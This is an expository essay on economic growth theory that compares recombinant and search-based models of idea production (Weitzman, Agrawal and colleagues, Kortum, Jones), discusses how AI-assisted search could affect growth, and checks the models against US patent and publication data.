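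The way a society organises research can also raise the cost of ideas. *IPRs, Knowledge Production, and Endogenous Growth* (Privileggi and Ramello, 2008) replaces the competing research firms with a monopolist that owns the rights to new knowledge. Ideas then cost society more at any given stock of knowledge. An economy that keeps growing has the same long-run growth path as it would with competition, but some economies that would have grown with competition may stagnate.

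Tsur and Zemel show that a constant research share, which Weitzman assumes, is the best choice in the long run. The size of the share is less convincing, because with the numbers above and a weight of one third for capital, their formula gives about 27% of output, whereas the United States spends between 3% and 4% on measured research and development. Part of the gap may come from the model's broad definition of knowledge, which could include education. Real firms also have less reason to pay for research than a government that counts everyone's gains. Still, the model explains why growth could be constant much better than it explains why growth is 2%.

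### When the capacity to search is scarce

Agrawal and colleagues treat researchers' limits as the bottleneck. Each researcher can know or look up only part of what humanity knows, and can find only some of the useful combinations within that part. In their model, testing a combination has no price, and the number of discoveries depends on how many researchers there are, how much knowledge each can reach and how well they search it.

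If the world's stock of knowledge is A, each researcher has access to A^φ ideas, where φ (phi) lies between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5, a researcher can reach 100 ideas out of 10,000, or 1%, but only 1,000 out of a million, or 0.1%. The accessible ideas can form 2^(A^φ) combinations. The number of new ideas per year is then

dA/dt = β · L^λ · [(2^(A^φ))^θ − 1] / θ

L is now the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 if some researchers duplicate others' discoveries. β (beta) scales the whole result. The exponent θ (theta) measures how well researchers turn possible combinations into discoveries. If θ is 1, discoveries grow in proportion to the number of combinations, as in the TAP equation. As θ approaches zero, the expression in brackets divided by θ approaches ln 2 · A^φ, so discoveries grow only in proportion to the number of accessible ideas.

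The table shows how many discoveries one researcher makes if β is 1.

| Accessible ideas | θ = 0 | θ = 0.01 | θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| 100 | 69 | 100 | 10,230 |
| 1,000 | 693 | 102,300 | about 10^31 |

With ten accessible ideas, the value of θ hardly matters, but with a thousand, a researcher with a θ of just 0.01 is almost 150 times as productive as one with a θ of zero.

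Agrawal and colleagues relate θ to Kauffman's earlier picture of a landscape in which each point is a recipe and the height of the point is the recipe's value. An inventor who starts from a known recipe and changes one ingredient at a time can reach 100 neighbouring recipes with 100 accessible ideas, and 200 with 200. This local search corresponds to a θ of zero. With a positive θ, the inventor can search more of the landscape, including recipes far from any known one.

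The model also covers teams. If θ is zero, two researchers who each have 50 ideas, with no overlap, make 35 discoveries each when they work alone and 69 in total when they pool their ideas, so a team gains nothing. If θ is 0.1, they make 310 each alone and 10,230 together. Better search and easier collaboration therefore reinforce each other.

To get steady growth out of this function, Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ falls towards zero as knowledge grows. The equation then becomes one that growth economists had long used, dA/dt = β · ln 2 · L^λ · A^φ. Its growth rate is constant only if the growing number of researchers exactly makes up for the shrinking share of knowledge that each can reach. If the population and the number of researchers both grow at a rate n, this happens at

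g = λn/(1 − φ)

With n at 1% a year, φ at 0.5 and λ at 1, g is 2% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, g falls to zero, because ideas make the economy richer but do not create more researchers. In Weitzman's model, by contrast, a constant labour force can sustain exponential growth forever, because richer people pay for more tests.

### What better search would do

Agrawal and colleagues built the model to work out how artificial intelligence could affect growth. The effect depends on which part of the equation AI improves.

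Some tools, such as Google, help researchers find existing knowledge. The chapter also names BenchSci, which extracts information about antibodies from millions of papers so that scientists can choose the right ones for their experiments. Such tools raise φ, which increases growth permanently. In the example above, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts long-run growth from 2% to 2.5%.

Other tools predict which combinations will work. Atomwise, for example, uses deep learning to predict which molecules might make good drugs. These tools raise θ, which speeds up discovery, perhaps greatly. But since θ eventually falls back to zero, so does the extra growth. The economy ends up with more knowledge than it would have without them, but the same long-run growth rate. Raising β has the same kind of temporary effect.

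If θ instead settles at any positive value, the growth rate eventually rises without limit. Agrawal and colleagues describe this as a possible route to an "economic singularity", in which AI causes economic growth to accelerate sharply. Their prediction that AI will not cause this in the long run therefore depends entirely on the assumption that θ returns to zero.

They justify the assumption by saying that they expect the combinatorial explosion to overwhelm any discovery technology eventually. They also like that it avoids unlimited growth rates, which would break any reasonable growth model and any real economy. Clancy finds the argument convincing and points out that the American patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 detailed subclasses. Treating each subclass as an ingredient gives about 10^45,181 combinations, more than any computer could search.

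θ can be positive even if researchers examine almost none of the possible combinations, as long as they get better at guessing where to look as the number of combinations grows. In the table, a researcher with 1,000 accessible ideas and a θ of 0.01 makes 102,300 discoveries out of about 10^301 combinations, or roughly 1 in 10^296. Chemists, for example, already find drugs while ignoring nearly all possible molecules.

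A better reason to expect θ to fall eventually is that a machine needs at least one step of computation to write down each discovery. With 10,000 accessible ideas, a θ of 0.01 would give about 10^32 discoveries per researcher, so θ must fall at some point, for AI systems as well as for people. Growth could still reach extraordinary rates before then. Agrawal and colleagues are therefore probably right about the very long run, but their model doesn't determine how long the acceleration would last or how large it would be.

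### Does the cost of a useful idea stay constant?

Both models can produce steady growth, but each needs an assumption about how the difficulty of research changes. In Weitzman's model, the function that links spending to success must stay the same over time. Clancy calls the constant share of useful ideas a "buried assumption" that could fail in either direction, because ideas built from many other ideas may be harder to combine, while AI may make it easier to find combinations that work.

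Growth depends on the testing cost divided by the hit rate, so steady growth does not require both to be constant. If both halve, a useful idea costs the same as before, but nothing in Weitzman's model makes them fall at the same rate. Clancy points out that, if the values of new ideas follow a thin-tailed distribution, the number of tests needed for each improvement grows faster than exponentially, so the cost of a test would have to fall faster than exponentially to compensate.

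Rising wages are a more ordinary reason to expect the cost of a test to rise. In Weitzman's model, researchers pay for tests with general output, which assumes that research uses the same mix of labour and machines as the rest of the economy. If a test instead takes a fixed number of hours of a scientist's time, its cost doubles whenever productivity doubles, because wages rise roughly in line with productivity. In this case, shown in the last row of the table of changing costs, growth falls from 2% to 0.5% over 150 years. The cost would stay constant only if scientists' testing speed grew as fast as productivity in the rest of the economy. Better instruments may have made this possible in some fields, but it is not guaranteed.

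A society can offset rising research costs by putting a larger share of its resources into research. If the cost of an idea doubles each time productivity doubles, keeping growth at 2% for 150 years requires the research share to rise about 20-fold, for example from 0.15% to 3% of output. This is possible, and growth would look steady throughout. Keeping the same growth rate for another 150 years would require raising the share from 3% to nearly 60%, and within the following century it would have to exceed 100%.

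## Models in which better ideas become rarer

In Weitzman's model, a combination either works or fails, and progress means finding more that work. But inventions also differ in how well they work, and many replace something older. In *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Clancy points out that the light bulb's value came mainly from giving better light than a candle, and very little from adding to the number of useful light sources.

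Other economists therefore treat research as a search for the best recipe for each activity, such as lighting a room. People test one recipe after another and use the best they have found. The better that recipe is, the fewer of the remaining ones can beat it, so the search itself causes fishing out. How much this slows growth depends on the search distribution, which gives the probability that a newly tested recipe reaches any given level of productivity.

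### One chance in K

Suppose researchers draw recipes for a product independently from one probability distribution. After they have tested K recipes, the chance that the next one will be the best so far is about 1/K, whatever the distribution, because each of the K + 1 recipes is equally likely to be the best. Jones compares this with weather records. In a stable climate without seasons, the chance that today is the hottest of K days would be 1/K.

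In *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, Kortum (1994) adds up the chances that each new recipe beats all earlier ones. The first recipe is certain to set a record, the second has a chance of 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. For K recipes, the total is close to ln K + 0.58, where ln is the natural logarithm. A hundred recipes therefore yield about 5 records on average, ten thousand yield about 10, and a million about 14. Every tenfold increase in the number of recipes tested adds about 2.3 records.

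The TAP equation predicts explosive growth unless the hit rate, the share of combinations that succeed, keeps falling as combinations multiply, and nothing in the equation makes it fall. In a search for the best technique, the hit rate falls automatically because each new technique must beat the best one found so far.

Growth also depends on how much better each new record is. Let F̄(x) be the share of all recipes with a productivity above x. Jones proves that after K tests the productivity Z of the best recipe satisfies, apart from random variation,

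F̄(Z) = 1/K

After a million tests, the best recipe found is typically one that only one in a million recipes would beat. This holds for any continuous search distribution, so how fast productivity grows depends only on how far along the tail that one-in-a-million point lies.

### Steady growth from a Pareto tail

With a Pareto tail, F̄(x) = x^(−β). The parameter β (beta) measures how quickly good recipes become rare. If β is 2, one recipe in a hundred has a productivity above 10, one in ten thousand is above 100, and one in a million is above 1,000. Setting x^(−β) equal to 1/K gives Z = K^(1/β), and therefore

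growth of productivity = growth of K / β

If the amount of research has grown by 4% a year for long enough, the total number of past tests also grows by 4% a year. With a β of 2, productivity then grows by 2% a year. The number of tests doubles about every 18 years, and productivity doubles about every 35.

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), Kortum tried to explain why patenting had stayed roughly constant for forty years while research employment rose sharply, and why productivity growth had neither risen with research nor fallen. In his model, researchers need more and more tests to find an improvement, but the average improvement always raises productivity by the same percentage.

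In the 1994 paper, Kortum proves that only a Pareto distribution keeps the percentage size of improvements independent of how good the current technique is. With a β of 2, a quarter of the recipes that beat a productivity of 10 also beat 20, and a quarter of those that beat 1,000 also beat 2,000. In the example, each product gets a better technique about once every 25 years, and a typical improvement is about 65%, which works out at 2% a year.

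*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) presents a growth model about people's skills with a similar condition. Output in the model can keep growing only if the initial distribution of skills has a Pareto-type tail.

In Kortum's model, firms keep doing research as success becomes rarer because a growing economy makes more of each product, so a better technique earns more. The value of a patent rises as fast as the cost of the research needed to get one, so a constant share of people go into research.

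If the number of researchers stopped growing, productivity growth would fall toward zero. After 50 years of constant research, another year adds only 2% to the total number of tests, and after 100 years only 1%. With a β of 2, productivity would grow by 1% a year after 50 years and 0.5% after 100. Steady growth in Kortum's model therefore depends on a growing population to supply more researchers, as in the model by Agrawal and colleagues.

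Kortum also checked the model against American data for 1957 to 1989. The number of research scientists and engineers in industry grew by 3.6% a year and total factor productivity in manufacturing by 2.0%, which implies a β of about 1.8. Productivity in the whole private business sector grew by 1.3% a year, which implies a β of about 2.8.

The model reproduces the trends in research and productivity much better than the amount of research. Firms' research spending was about 3.3% of what the country paid its employees. With a β of 2.8, research should be so profitable that they would spend at least four times as much. The model fits actual spending only if β is between about 10 and 20, and then industrial research accounts for less than 0.4 percentage points of growth a year. Kortum suggests that imitation may explain why firms spent less than the model predicts, since they earn less from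 an invention if rivals can copy it.

### What happens with a thin tail

Jones was uneasy about the Pareto distribution for another reason, which is that Kortum has to assume it from the start. Economists also find Pareto distributions in city sizes, incomes and wealth, but they can usually derive those from some process of growth.

A thin tail is at least as natural a guess. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* uses the normal distribution, the bell curve that results from averaging many separate influences. A recipe that mixes many ingredients might well be such an average. The table shows how many recipes researchers must test, on average, to beat a given productivity if productivities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last column gives the fewest ingredients that can form that many recipes.

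| Productivity to beat | Tests needed | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 44 | 6 |
| 3 | 741 | 10 |
| 4 | 32,000 | 15 |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 22 |
| 6 | 1 billion | 30 |

If the total number of tests grows by 4% a year, raising the best productivity from 2 to 3, a 50% improvement, takes about 70 years. Raising it from 5 to 6 takes about 145 years, although the improvement is only 20%. Productivity growth over those 145 years averages little more than 0.1% a year.

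If the productivity of recipes follows an exponential distribution, with tail F̄(x) = e^(−x) in suitable units, the best of K tested recipes has a productivity of about ln K. When K grows by 4% a year, productivity rises by 0.04 units a year. After a thousand tests, productivity is about 7 and grows by 0.6% a year. After a million, it is about 14 and grows by 0.3%, and after a billion, it is about 21 and grows by 0.2%. Exponential growth in the number of tests thus produces only linear growth in productivity, as Kortum had already noted.

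The last column of the table suggests a way out. The number of tests rises from 3.5 million to a billion between the last two rows, but the number of ingredients rises only from 22 to 30. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones therefore drops the Pareto tail and lets the number of tests grow with the number of combinations. His researchers know the productivity of every recipe that N ingredients can form, so K is 2^N. With an exponential tail, the best productivity is then

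Z = ln(2^N) = N · ln 2 ≈ 0.69 · N

Productivity is proportional to the number of ingredients, N, so if N grows by 2% a year, productivity does too. The number of recipes grows explosively, but good recipes become rarer at a rate that exactly offsets this explosive growth.

### What the growth rate depends on

In Jones's full model, researchers add new ingredients and learn the productivity of all the recipes these make possible. The number of ingredients added per year is

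dN/dt = α · R^λ · N^φ

R is the number of researchers, a constant share of the population, and α (alpha) sets the scale. Dividing by N shows that the growth rate of N is α · R^λ / N^(1−φ). It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, which means that λ times the growth of R must equal (1 − φ) times the growth of N. The long-run growth rate of output per person is therefore

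g = λ · g_L / ((1 − φ) · β)

- g_L is the growth rate of the population, and so of the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) is again below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work.
- φ (phi) is positive if past work makes it easier to add ingredients, and negative if it makes it harder. It must be below 1.
- β again measures how quickly good recipes become rare, now within the class of thin tails. It is 1 for an exponential tail and 2 for a normal one.

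If the population grows 1% a year, λ is 1 and φ is 0.5, growth is 2% a year with an exponential tail and 1% with a normal tail. If φ is zero instead, growth is 1% with an exponential tail and 0.5% with a normal tail. Without population growth, g is zero.

The formula looks like the one Agrawal and colleagues derived, with β added, but the models rest on opposite assumptions. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the explosion of combinations eventually stops helping researchers, whereas Jones assumes that researchers always take full advantage of it but that the scarcity of better recipes cancels the benefit.

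### Which tails give steady growth

This cancellation works only for some thin tails. The next table gives the typical productivity of the best recipe when researchers know every combination of 10, 20, 40 or 80 ingredients. N doubles from each column to the next, which takes 35 years if it grows by 2% a year. All the distributions are in their standard form, and the Pareto tail has a β of 2.

| Search distribution | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 40 | N = 80 | Growth in the long run |
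|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | linear |
| Normal | 3.1 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 10.2 | exponential, at half the rate of N |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.9 | 27.7 | 55.5 | exponential, at the rate of N |
| Lognormal | 22 | 117 | 1,150 | 27,000 | explosive |
| Pareto | 32 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1 trillion | explosive |

In the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, very high values are so rare that even with 2^N draws, the highest value rises by about the same small amount each time N doubles. With a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve, successive doublings of N raise productivity fivefold, then tenfold, then twenty-fourfold. A Pareto tail gives steady growth if the number of draws grows exponentially, but growth explodes with 2^N draws.

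Jones finds exactly when combinatorial growth in the number of tests gives steady exponential growth in productivity. If productivity rises by 1%, the share of recipes that beat it falls by some percentage, and that percentage must rise as a power of productivity. With an exponential tail it rises in proportion to productivity, and with a normal tail in proportion to the square of productivity, so both meet the condition. Several other standard distributions do too, including the gamma and the logistic. The percentage stays constant with a Pareto tail, rises too slowly with a lognormal, and rises too fast with a Gompertz.

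The result therefore doesn't depend on one exact value, but it fails for the lognormal distribution. The argument for a bell curve was that a recipe's productivity averages many influences. If the ingredients instead multiply one another's effects, as a better engine and a better wing might in an aircraft, the same argument leads to a lognormal distribution and explosive growth. To tell which case is closer to the truth, economists would need to know the productivity of ordinary failed recipes, which few inventors record.

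With a tail even fatter than Pareto, which Jones calls log-Pareto, a constant number of researchers could sustain exponential growth. He treats this as a mathematical illustration because it would imply far larger differences in firm size than economists observe. If productivity has an upper limit, growth cannot continue indefinitely, however many tests are run.

### Few large improvements or many small ones

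Kortum and Jones both explain steady growth, but they disagree about the inventions behind it. Kortum counts an idea as patentable if it beats the best existing technique, and Jones adopts the same definition. By the 1/K rule, the number of such improvements per product each year equals the number of new tests divided by the number of past tests, which is the growth rate of K.

In Kortum's model, the number of improvements per year is constant. If the number of tests grows 4% a year, an economy that makes a million products gets 40,000 improvements every year, even as the number of researchers keeps rising. In Jones's model, each new ingredient doubles the number of tests, K, and adds roughly 0.69 improvements per product. The number of ingredients added each year grows exponentially, so the number of improvements per year does too.

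The table compares the two models for a single product, assuming productivity grows by 2% a year in each. For Kortum's model, it uses the earlier example, with a β of 2. For Jones's model, it assumes an exponential tail and 1,000 ingredients at the start.

| Year | Kortum: improvements a year | Kortum: typical gain | Jones: improvements a year | Jones: average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 65% | 14 | 0.14% |
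| 35 | 0.04 | 65% | 28 | 0.07% |
| 70 | 0.04 | 65% | 56 | 0.04% |

Each improvement in Jones's columns adds the same absolute amount, so these are the "large" and "small" ideas he distinguished earlier. Here the distinction follows from the shape of the tail.

A constant flow of improvements would thus support Kortum's model, and an exponentially rising flow would support Jones's. Jones reads the growth in patents and publications as support for thin tails, though he grants that changes in patent law make patent counts hard to compare over time. The number of improvements per researcher is less informative, because it falls in Kortum's model but can rise, fall or stay constant in Jones's, depending on λ and φ.

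Profits are evidence against a thin tail. A firm with the best technique can charge more than its costs only until customers would do better with the second-best technique. With a Pareto tail, the average percentage lead over the second-best stays constant, but with a thin tail it shrinks towards zero, along with the profits that pay for research. Differences in productivity between products would also disappear.

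Jones admits that neither prediction fits the facts and that growth would slow in a market economy of this kind. He shows that growth would continue if researchers were allocated optimally, and he leaves the explanation of profits to a richer theory of competition. This is a serious gap in the model, since the growth he wants to explain took place in market economies.

### Nobody can test 2^N recipes

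The most common objection to Jones's model is that it requires too many tests. With the 1,000 ingredients in the last example, his researchers would have to know the productivity of about 10^301 recipes.

If each test required even a little labour or money, the number of tests could grow only about as fast as the economy. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* concludes that, with a thin tail, technological progress would then slow down.

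Jones's result holds even if researchers test only some of the recipes. If they tested one recipe in a billion, picked at random, they would do as well as if they had tested every recipe with 30 fewer ingredients, which is a small loss out of 1,000. If they tested only the square root of the total number of recipes, productivity with an exponential tail would be half as high but would grow just as fast. Even so, they would have far too many recipes to test, because 1,000 ingredients make about 10^301 recipes, and the square root of that is more than 10^150.

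One of Jones's answers to the objection is that the model predicts an exponentially rising flow of valuable ideas, which is roughly what he finds in the data. But this match doesn't show that researchers search 2^N recipes, since other models could predict the same flow.

Jones's more interesting answer is pre-screening. Perhaps people can dismiss bad ideas, such as chicken ice cream, at once and spend time only on good ones. In the simplest version of his model, the number of actual improvements grows in proportion to the number of researchers, so each researcher has to work through only a constant number of promising ideas. Jones compares inventors with chess grandmasters, who face a combinatorial explosion of possible continuations but often find the move that computers choose after searching billions of moves per second.

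He also quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote in 1910 that "sterile combinations do not even present themselves to the mind of the inventor." Poincaré compared the inventor to an examiner who questions only candidates who have passed an earlier exam. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* adds Poincaré's story of a sleepless night after black coffee, when ideas seemed to collide until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had shown that a new class of functions existed, and he needed only a few hours to write out the results.

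Inventors certainly pre-screen recipes, but Jones has to assume that they get better at it without limit. An inventor with 20 ingredients has to discard all but one in 100,000 recipes to reach a shortlist of ten, and an inventor with 40 has to discard all but one in 100 billion. Their judgement also has to become finer, because with a thin tail the best recipes are only slightly better than the runners-up. Chess is a weak comparison because its pieces have stayed the same for centuries, so grandmasters can build up experience of a fixed problem, whereas inventors keep getting new ingredients.

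Clancy suspects that the world will eventually become too complicated for anyone to sort the combinations efficiently, and that progress will then depend on how fast the resources for exploring them can grow.

Jones also mentions that research teams have been getting larger and that patents combine more technologies than before. Perhaps judging more complicated recipes takes a bigger team, in which case φ would be negative. Growth can still be steady if the labour needed to add an ingredient rises as some power of N. With a φ of −1, for example, growth is half what it would be with a φ of zero. But if the labour rose in proportion to the number of recipes, it would double with every ingredient. An exponentially growing number of researchers could then add only a fixed number of ingredients a year, and growth would fade.

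### Theory as a shortcut

Felin and Singell, in *Technology*, explain how pre-screening might work. They start from the TAP equation, in which the chance that people try a combination depends only on how many things it contains. The equation therefore gives every combination of three things the same chance, even though some are far more promising than others. The Wright brothers, in an example Felin and Singell take from Koppl and his co-authors, did not try combining locomotives, ink pots and mustard seeds.

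Koppl and his co-authors believe technology advances mostly by trial and error, or in their words by "tinkering, not thinkering". Felin and Singell reply that blind trial would almost never succeed. Ten random keystrokes on a 50-key typewriter have about one chance in 98 quadrillion of spelling "technology". Felin and Singell argue that inventors start from a theory of what causes what, and use it to decide which experiments are worth doing and even which things count as possible ingredients.

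If the typist learned after each keystroke whether that letter was right, they would need at most 500 keystrokes, because each of the ten letters takes no more than 50 tries. This feedback makes the search easy even if the typist has no idea what the word is. A theory can help in the same way, by breaking a large problem into parts that an inventor can test separately. The Wright brothers, for instance, could study wings in a wind tunnel without building a whole aircraft each time.

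Felin and Singell argue convincingly that inventors don't search blindly. But they don't estimate how much theory narrows the search, or whether it narrows the search more as ingredients accumulate, as Jones's model requires.

### Are the draws independent?

Shortcuts of this kind conflict with another of Jones's assumptions, that draws are independent. Under that assumption, researchers can learn nothing about untested recipes from the ones they have tested. An inventor might still recognise a bad recipe quickly, but would have to look at each one separately. Poincaré's inventor rules out whole groups of recipes without looking at them, which is possible only if similar recipes have similar productivity.

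In reality, similar recipes often produce similar results. A cake with slightly more sugar tastes much like the original. This makes searching easier, but it also means 2^N recipes give fewer than 2^N independent chances of a good result.

Jones leaves such correlation for future research, but he expects his result to survive if the similarity between recipes fades quickly. Each group of related recipes would then count as a single draw. If every thousand recipes behaved like one, the effect would be the same as losing about ten ingredients, and the long-run growth rate would not change.

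Strong correlation changes the problem more, because it can make the best recipe easy to find. Suppose each ingredient adds or subtracts a fixed amount of productivity, whatever else is in the recipe. Researchers could then test the ingredients one at a time and combine all the helpful ones. With 1,000 ingredients, they would find the best of the 10^301 recipes in 1,000 tests. If new ingredients were on average as good as the old ones, productivity would still grow in proportion to the number of ingredients, N, as in Jones's model with an exponential tail, but this growth would not depend on the explosion of combinations.

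Real technologies lie between this case and complete independence. The closer they are to this case, the more believable it is that researchers can find the best recipes, and the less the 2^N possible combinations help explain growth.

### Does the distribution stay the same?

The models so far also assume that researchers always draw from the same distribution. The teaching note *Innovation as a search process* objects that researchers would then still be searching "the same old distribution" after technology has moved on. People learn from the state of the art and look for more advanced techniques. An engineer designing a lamp today, for example, does not start by considering candles and torches.

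The note therefore assumes that the productivity of the worst recipe researchers would consider rises in proportion to that of the best existing one. If the worst is always a tenth as productive as the best, and the Pareto tail has a β of 2, one test in a hundred yields an improvement, however advanced the technology. With four tests a year, each product improves once every 25 years on average, which produces growth of 2% a year without any increase in research.

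This removes Kortum's conclusion that growth needs an ever larger number of researchers. But growth stays steady only if the distribution improves in exact proportion to the best technique. If the distribution improves more slowly, improvements become rarer again and growth fades. If it improves faster, growth accelerates. Kortum kept the distribution fixed in 1994 for simplicity and left such spillovers for later work. According to the note, his 1997 article lets the distribution improve at a rate that depends on how much research people do.

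Jones defends the assumption that the distribution is fixed. One can think of it as covering all technologies, past, present and future, each with its own productivity. His model allows for the fact that nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors, because inventions become ingredients for later recipes. Each invention therefore gives access to more of the distribution, which can look as if the distribution itself were improving.

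This answers the point about the order of inventions better than the point about learning. Engineers who know which kinds of parts work well together can choose better recipes even from the ingredients they already have. In the model in *Inventing by combining pre-existing technologies* (Clancy, 2018), inventors use up the best combinations (fishing out), but they also learn which technologies can be combined, which makes new ideas feasible. Clancy tests the model on more than 80 years of American patents and finds a pattern consistent with both learning and fishing out.

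## Patent and publication records

Kortum's model predicts a constant number of improvements each year, and Jones's predicts a number that rises exponentially. Patents are a natural place to check these predictions, because American law grants them only for inventions that are new, useful and not obvious, and the records go back to 1790.

### Total counts

The US patent office granted American inventors about 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985. Kortum designed his model to explain this constant number, which fits a Pareto tail.

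The number of patents rose sharply after 1985. American inventors received 186,000 in 2019, which works out to growth of 4.6% a year, and foreign inventors received another 204,000. Jones points out that this rise should have made the economy grow eight times as fast if patents were still worth as much as Kortum's model implies. It did not, so he concludes that the typical idea is small, as a thin tail would imply.

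He prefers the total that includes foreigners' patents because a country's growth depends on the ideas people use there, wherever they come from. This reasoning holds less well for patents than for ideas, because a Japanese firm that starts filing in the United States adds to the count even if Americans were already using its inventions. Still, the domestic count alone rose almost fivefold.

The timing of the rise is a bigger problem. Patenting was flat for seventy years, then rose sharply while legal reforms were changing what a patent meant. Inventors can now patent computer programs and business methods, for instance. If firms patent things they would once have kept secret or not bothered to protect, the count rises without any increase in invention. Jones accepts that the true number of new ideas might therefore be constant.

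To avoid this problem, he looks at 129 classes of technology between 1950 and 1990, before most of the surge. Patenting fell in only eight of them, mainly in shrinking or offshored industries such as leather and railways, and the weighted average growth rate was 3.6% a year. But growth at that rate for forty years would have quadrupled the number of patents, while the domestic total was about the same in 1985 as in 1950. Foreign inventors probably explain part of the difference, so the problem of the Japanese firm arises again.

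Academic publications, which American patent law doesn't directly affect, also increased between 1970 and 2020. The number published each year grew by 3.3% annually in Google Scholar, 4.3% in Web of Science and 4.4% in Scopus, a five- to ninefold increase. This growth also favours a thin tail, but only weakly, because a publication doesn't have to improve on anything, whereas both models count only recipes that beat the best existing one.

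### Breakthrough patents

Another way to avoid distortion from the legal changes is to count only important patents, since inventors would presumably have patented a great invention under the old rules too. Economists usually measure importance by citations, but the patent office has recorded these consistently only since 1947. For example, Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent had ten citations by 2018, the first from 1956.

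Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, instead compared the wording of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. Two patents count as similar if they share words that were rare when the earlier one appeared. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for a motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", so later patents with that phrase score as similar to it, even though the phrase has since become common.

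A patent's importance score is its total similarity to patents from the next ten years divided by its total similarity to patents from the previous five. The score is high if few inventors had written about the subject before and many did afterwards.

To check the new measure, Kelly and colleagues collected about 250 famous patents. On average, these ranked higher than 74% of all patents by the new measure and 54% by citations. After an adjustment for differences between years, the figures rose to 78% and 75%. The new measure also badly misranks some patents, such as those for pasteurisation and Morse code, which it places in the bottom fifth.

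A patent counts as a breakthrough if its score, minus the average score for its year, is in the top 10% of all patents from all years. Jones calculates from these data that the yearly number of breakthroughs rose fourfold between 1900 and 1980 and more than twentyfold over the whole century. The number climbed until the late 1930s, collapsed during the Second World War and stayed fairly level from 1950 to 1980. It then grew roughly eightfold by 2002.

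This is far from the constant flow in Kortum's model, but the definition of a breakthrough ties the number of breakthroughs to the number of patents. If scores were spread around each year's average in the same way every year, a tenth of each year's patents would be breakthroughs, so eight times as many patents would mean eight times as many breakthroughs. Adding many minor patents would also raise the count, because it would lower the year's average and put more of the better patents over the threshold.

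Breakthroughs rose by a much larger factor than patents as a whole, so growth in the number of patents cannot fully explain the increase. But Kelly and colleagues warn that their measure may overrate patents in a field where firms have only recently begun to patent, such as software, because many similar patents follow. Breakthroughs also grew fastest in computers and electronics, at 9.1% a year from 1950 to 2002. The average was 3.9% for all fields and 2.0% without computers and electronics.

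| Series | Period | Change | Tail it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents to American inventors | 1915–1985 | about constant | Pareto |
| Patents to American inventors | 1985–2019 | 4.6% a year | thin |
| Breakthrough patents | 1950–1980 | fairly constant | Pareto |
| Breakthrough patents | 1980–2002 | about eightfold | thin |
| Breakthroughs without computers and electronics | 1950–2002 | 2.0% a year | thin |
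| Academic publications | 1970–2020 | 3.3% to 4.4% a year | thin |

Neither model fits the whole century. The rising series are evidence for a thin tail, but most of the rise in patents comes after 1980, when the counts are hardest to compare with earlier ones.

Economic growth did not follow breakthrough patents closely. Kelly and colleagues find three waves of breakthroughs per person, in the 1870s, from 1920 to 1935 and from 1985 onwards. A rise of one standard deviation in breakthroughs per person is associated with productivity growth 0.5 to 2 percentage points a year higher over the next ten years. Yet by Gordon's estimates, total factor productivity grew more slowly from 2004 to 2014 than in any of his earlier periods. Jones suspects long delays and measurement problems.

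### New combinations of old technologies

Researchers use the patent office's classification to see whether inventions come from combining technologies. Examiners give each patent one or more of about 161,000 codes, which identify the technologies that make it new. Code 505/160, for example, stands for measuring or testing with superconductors that work above 30 kelvin.

*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) treats a patent's classification codes as ingredients and the set of them as a recipe. Of the patents from 1790 to 2010, 77% have at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, compared with about 12% now.

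Until about 1870, patents, codes and combinations all grew exponentially and at a similar pace. Then new codes became rare, but new combinations kept up with patents. Around 150,000 codes already existed by the late nineteenth century. About 60% of new patents have a set of codes that no earlier patent had, and the other 40% reuse an existing set. This ratio has hardly changed in almost two centuries.

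Inventors have used a tiny share of the possible combinations. The 161,000 codes can form about 13 billion pairs and 700 trillion groups of three. If 60% of about nine million patents introduced a new combination, inventors have used about five million combinations of all sizes. The gap keeps widening, even with few new codes, because patents combine more codes than they used to.

The patent record is evidence against a TAP equation with a constant success rate, in which inventors would use a fixed share of the possible combinations at each step. The share they actually use shrinks, and the number of new combinations grows only as fast as the number of patents. A shortage of inventors or of money for tests would have this effect, but so would a falling hit rate.

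Inventors don't choose combinations at random. When there were 10,000 codes, inventors had used about 10,000 of roughly a million possible combinations. Youn and colleagues estimate a chance of about one in 10,000 of choosing the same combination twice at random. But 40% of patents reuse a combination, which is far more than even one in a hundred, the share of possible combinations already in use. Many of these patents simply improve an existing invention, but inventors who work so close to what already exists are not making the independent draws that Jones's model assumes.

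### Are codes really ingredients?

If codes were the ingredients in Jones's model, productivity growth should have nearly stopped around 1900, when new codes largely stopped appearing. More than 90% of today's ingredients would also have existed before the transistor and nylon, which is hard to believe.

The way the office assigns codes explains part of this. When it creates a code, it also adds it to every older patent that fits. A code introduced in 1990 therefore counts as a nineteenth-century technology if it matches a single patent from 1860. Technologies from the last years of the data may not have their own codes yet. Both effects make ingredients appear to arrive earlier than they did. The count by Bellina and colleagues, in which codes increase roughly linearly until 1980, shows a much gentler slowdown.

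Codes also change after examiners first assign them. Oxford Martin School's *Can reorganising old ideas help us invent faster?* reports that examiners are more likely to reclassify newer patents than older ones, as people find new uses for the inventions. The combinations of codes on the most recent patents are therefore provisional.

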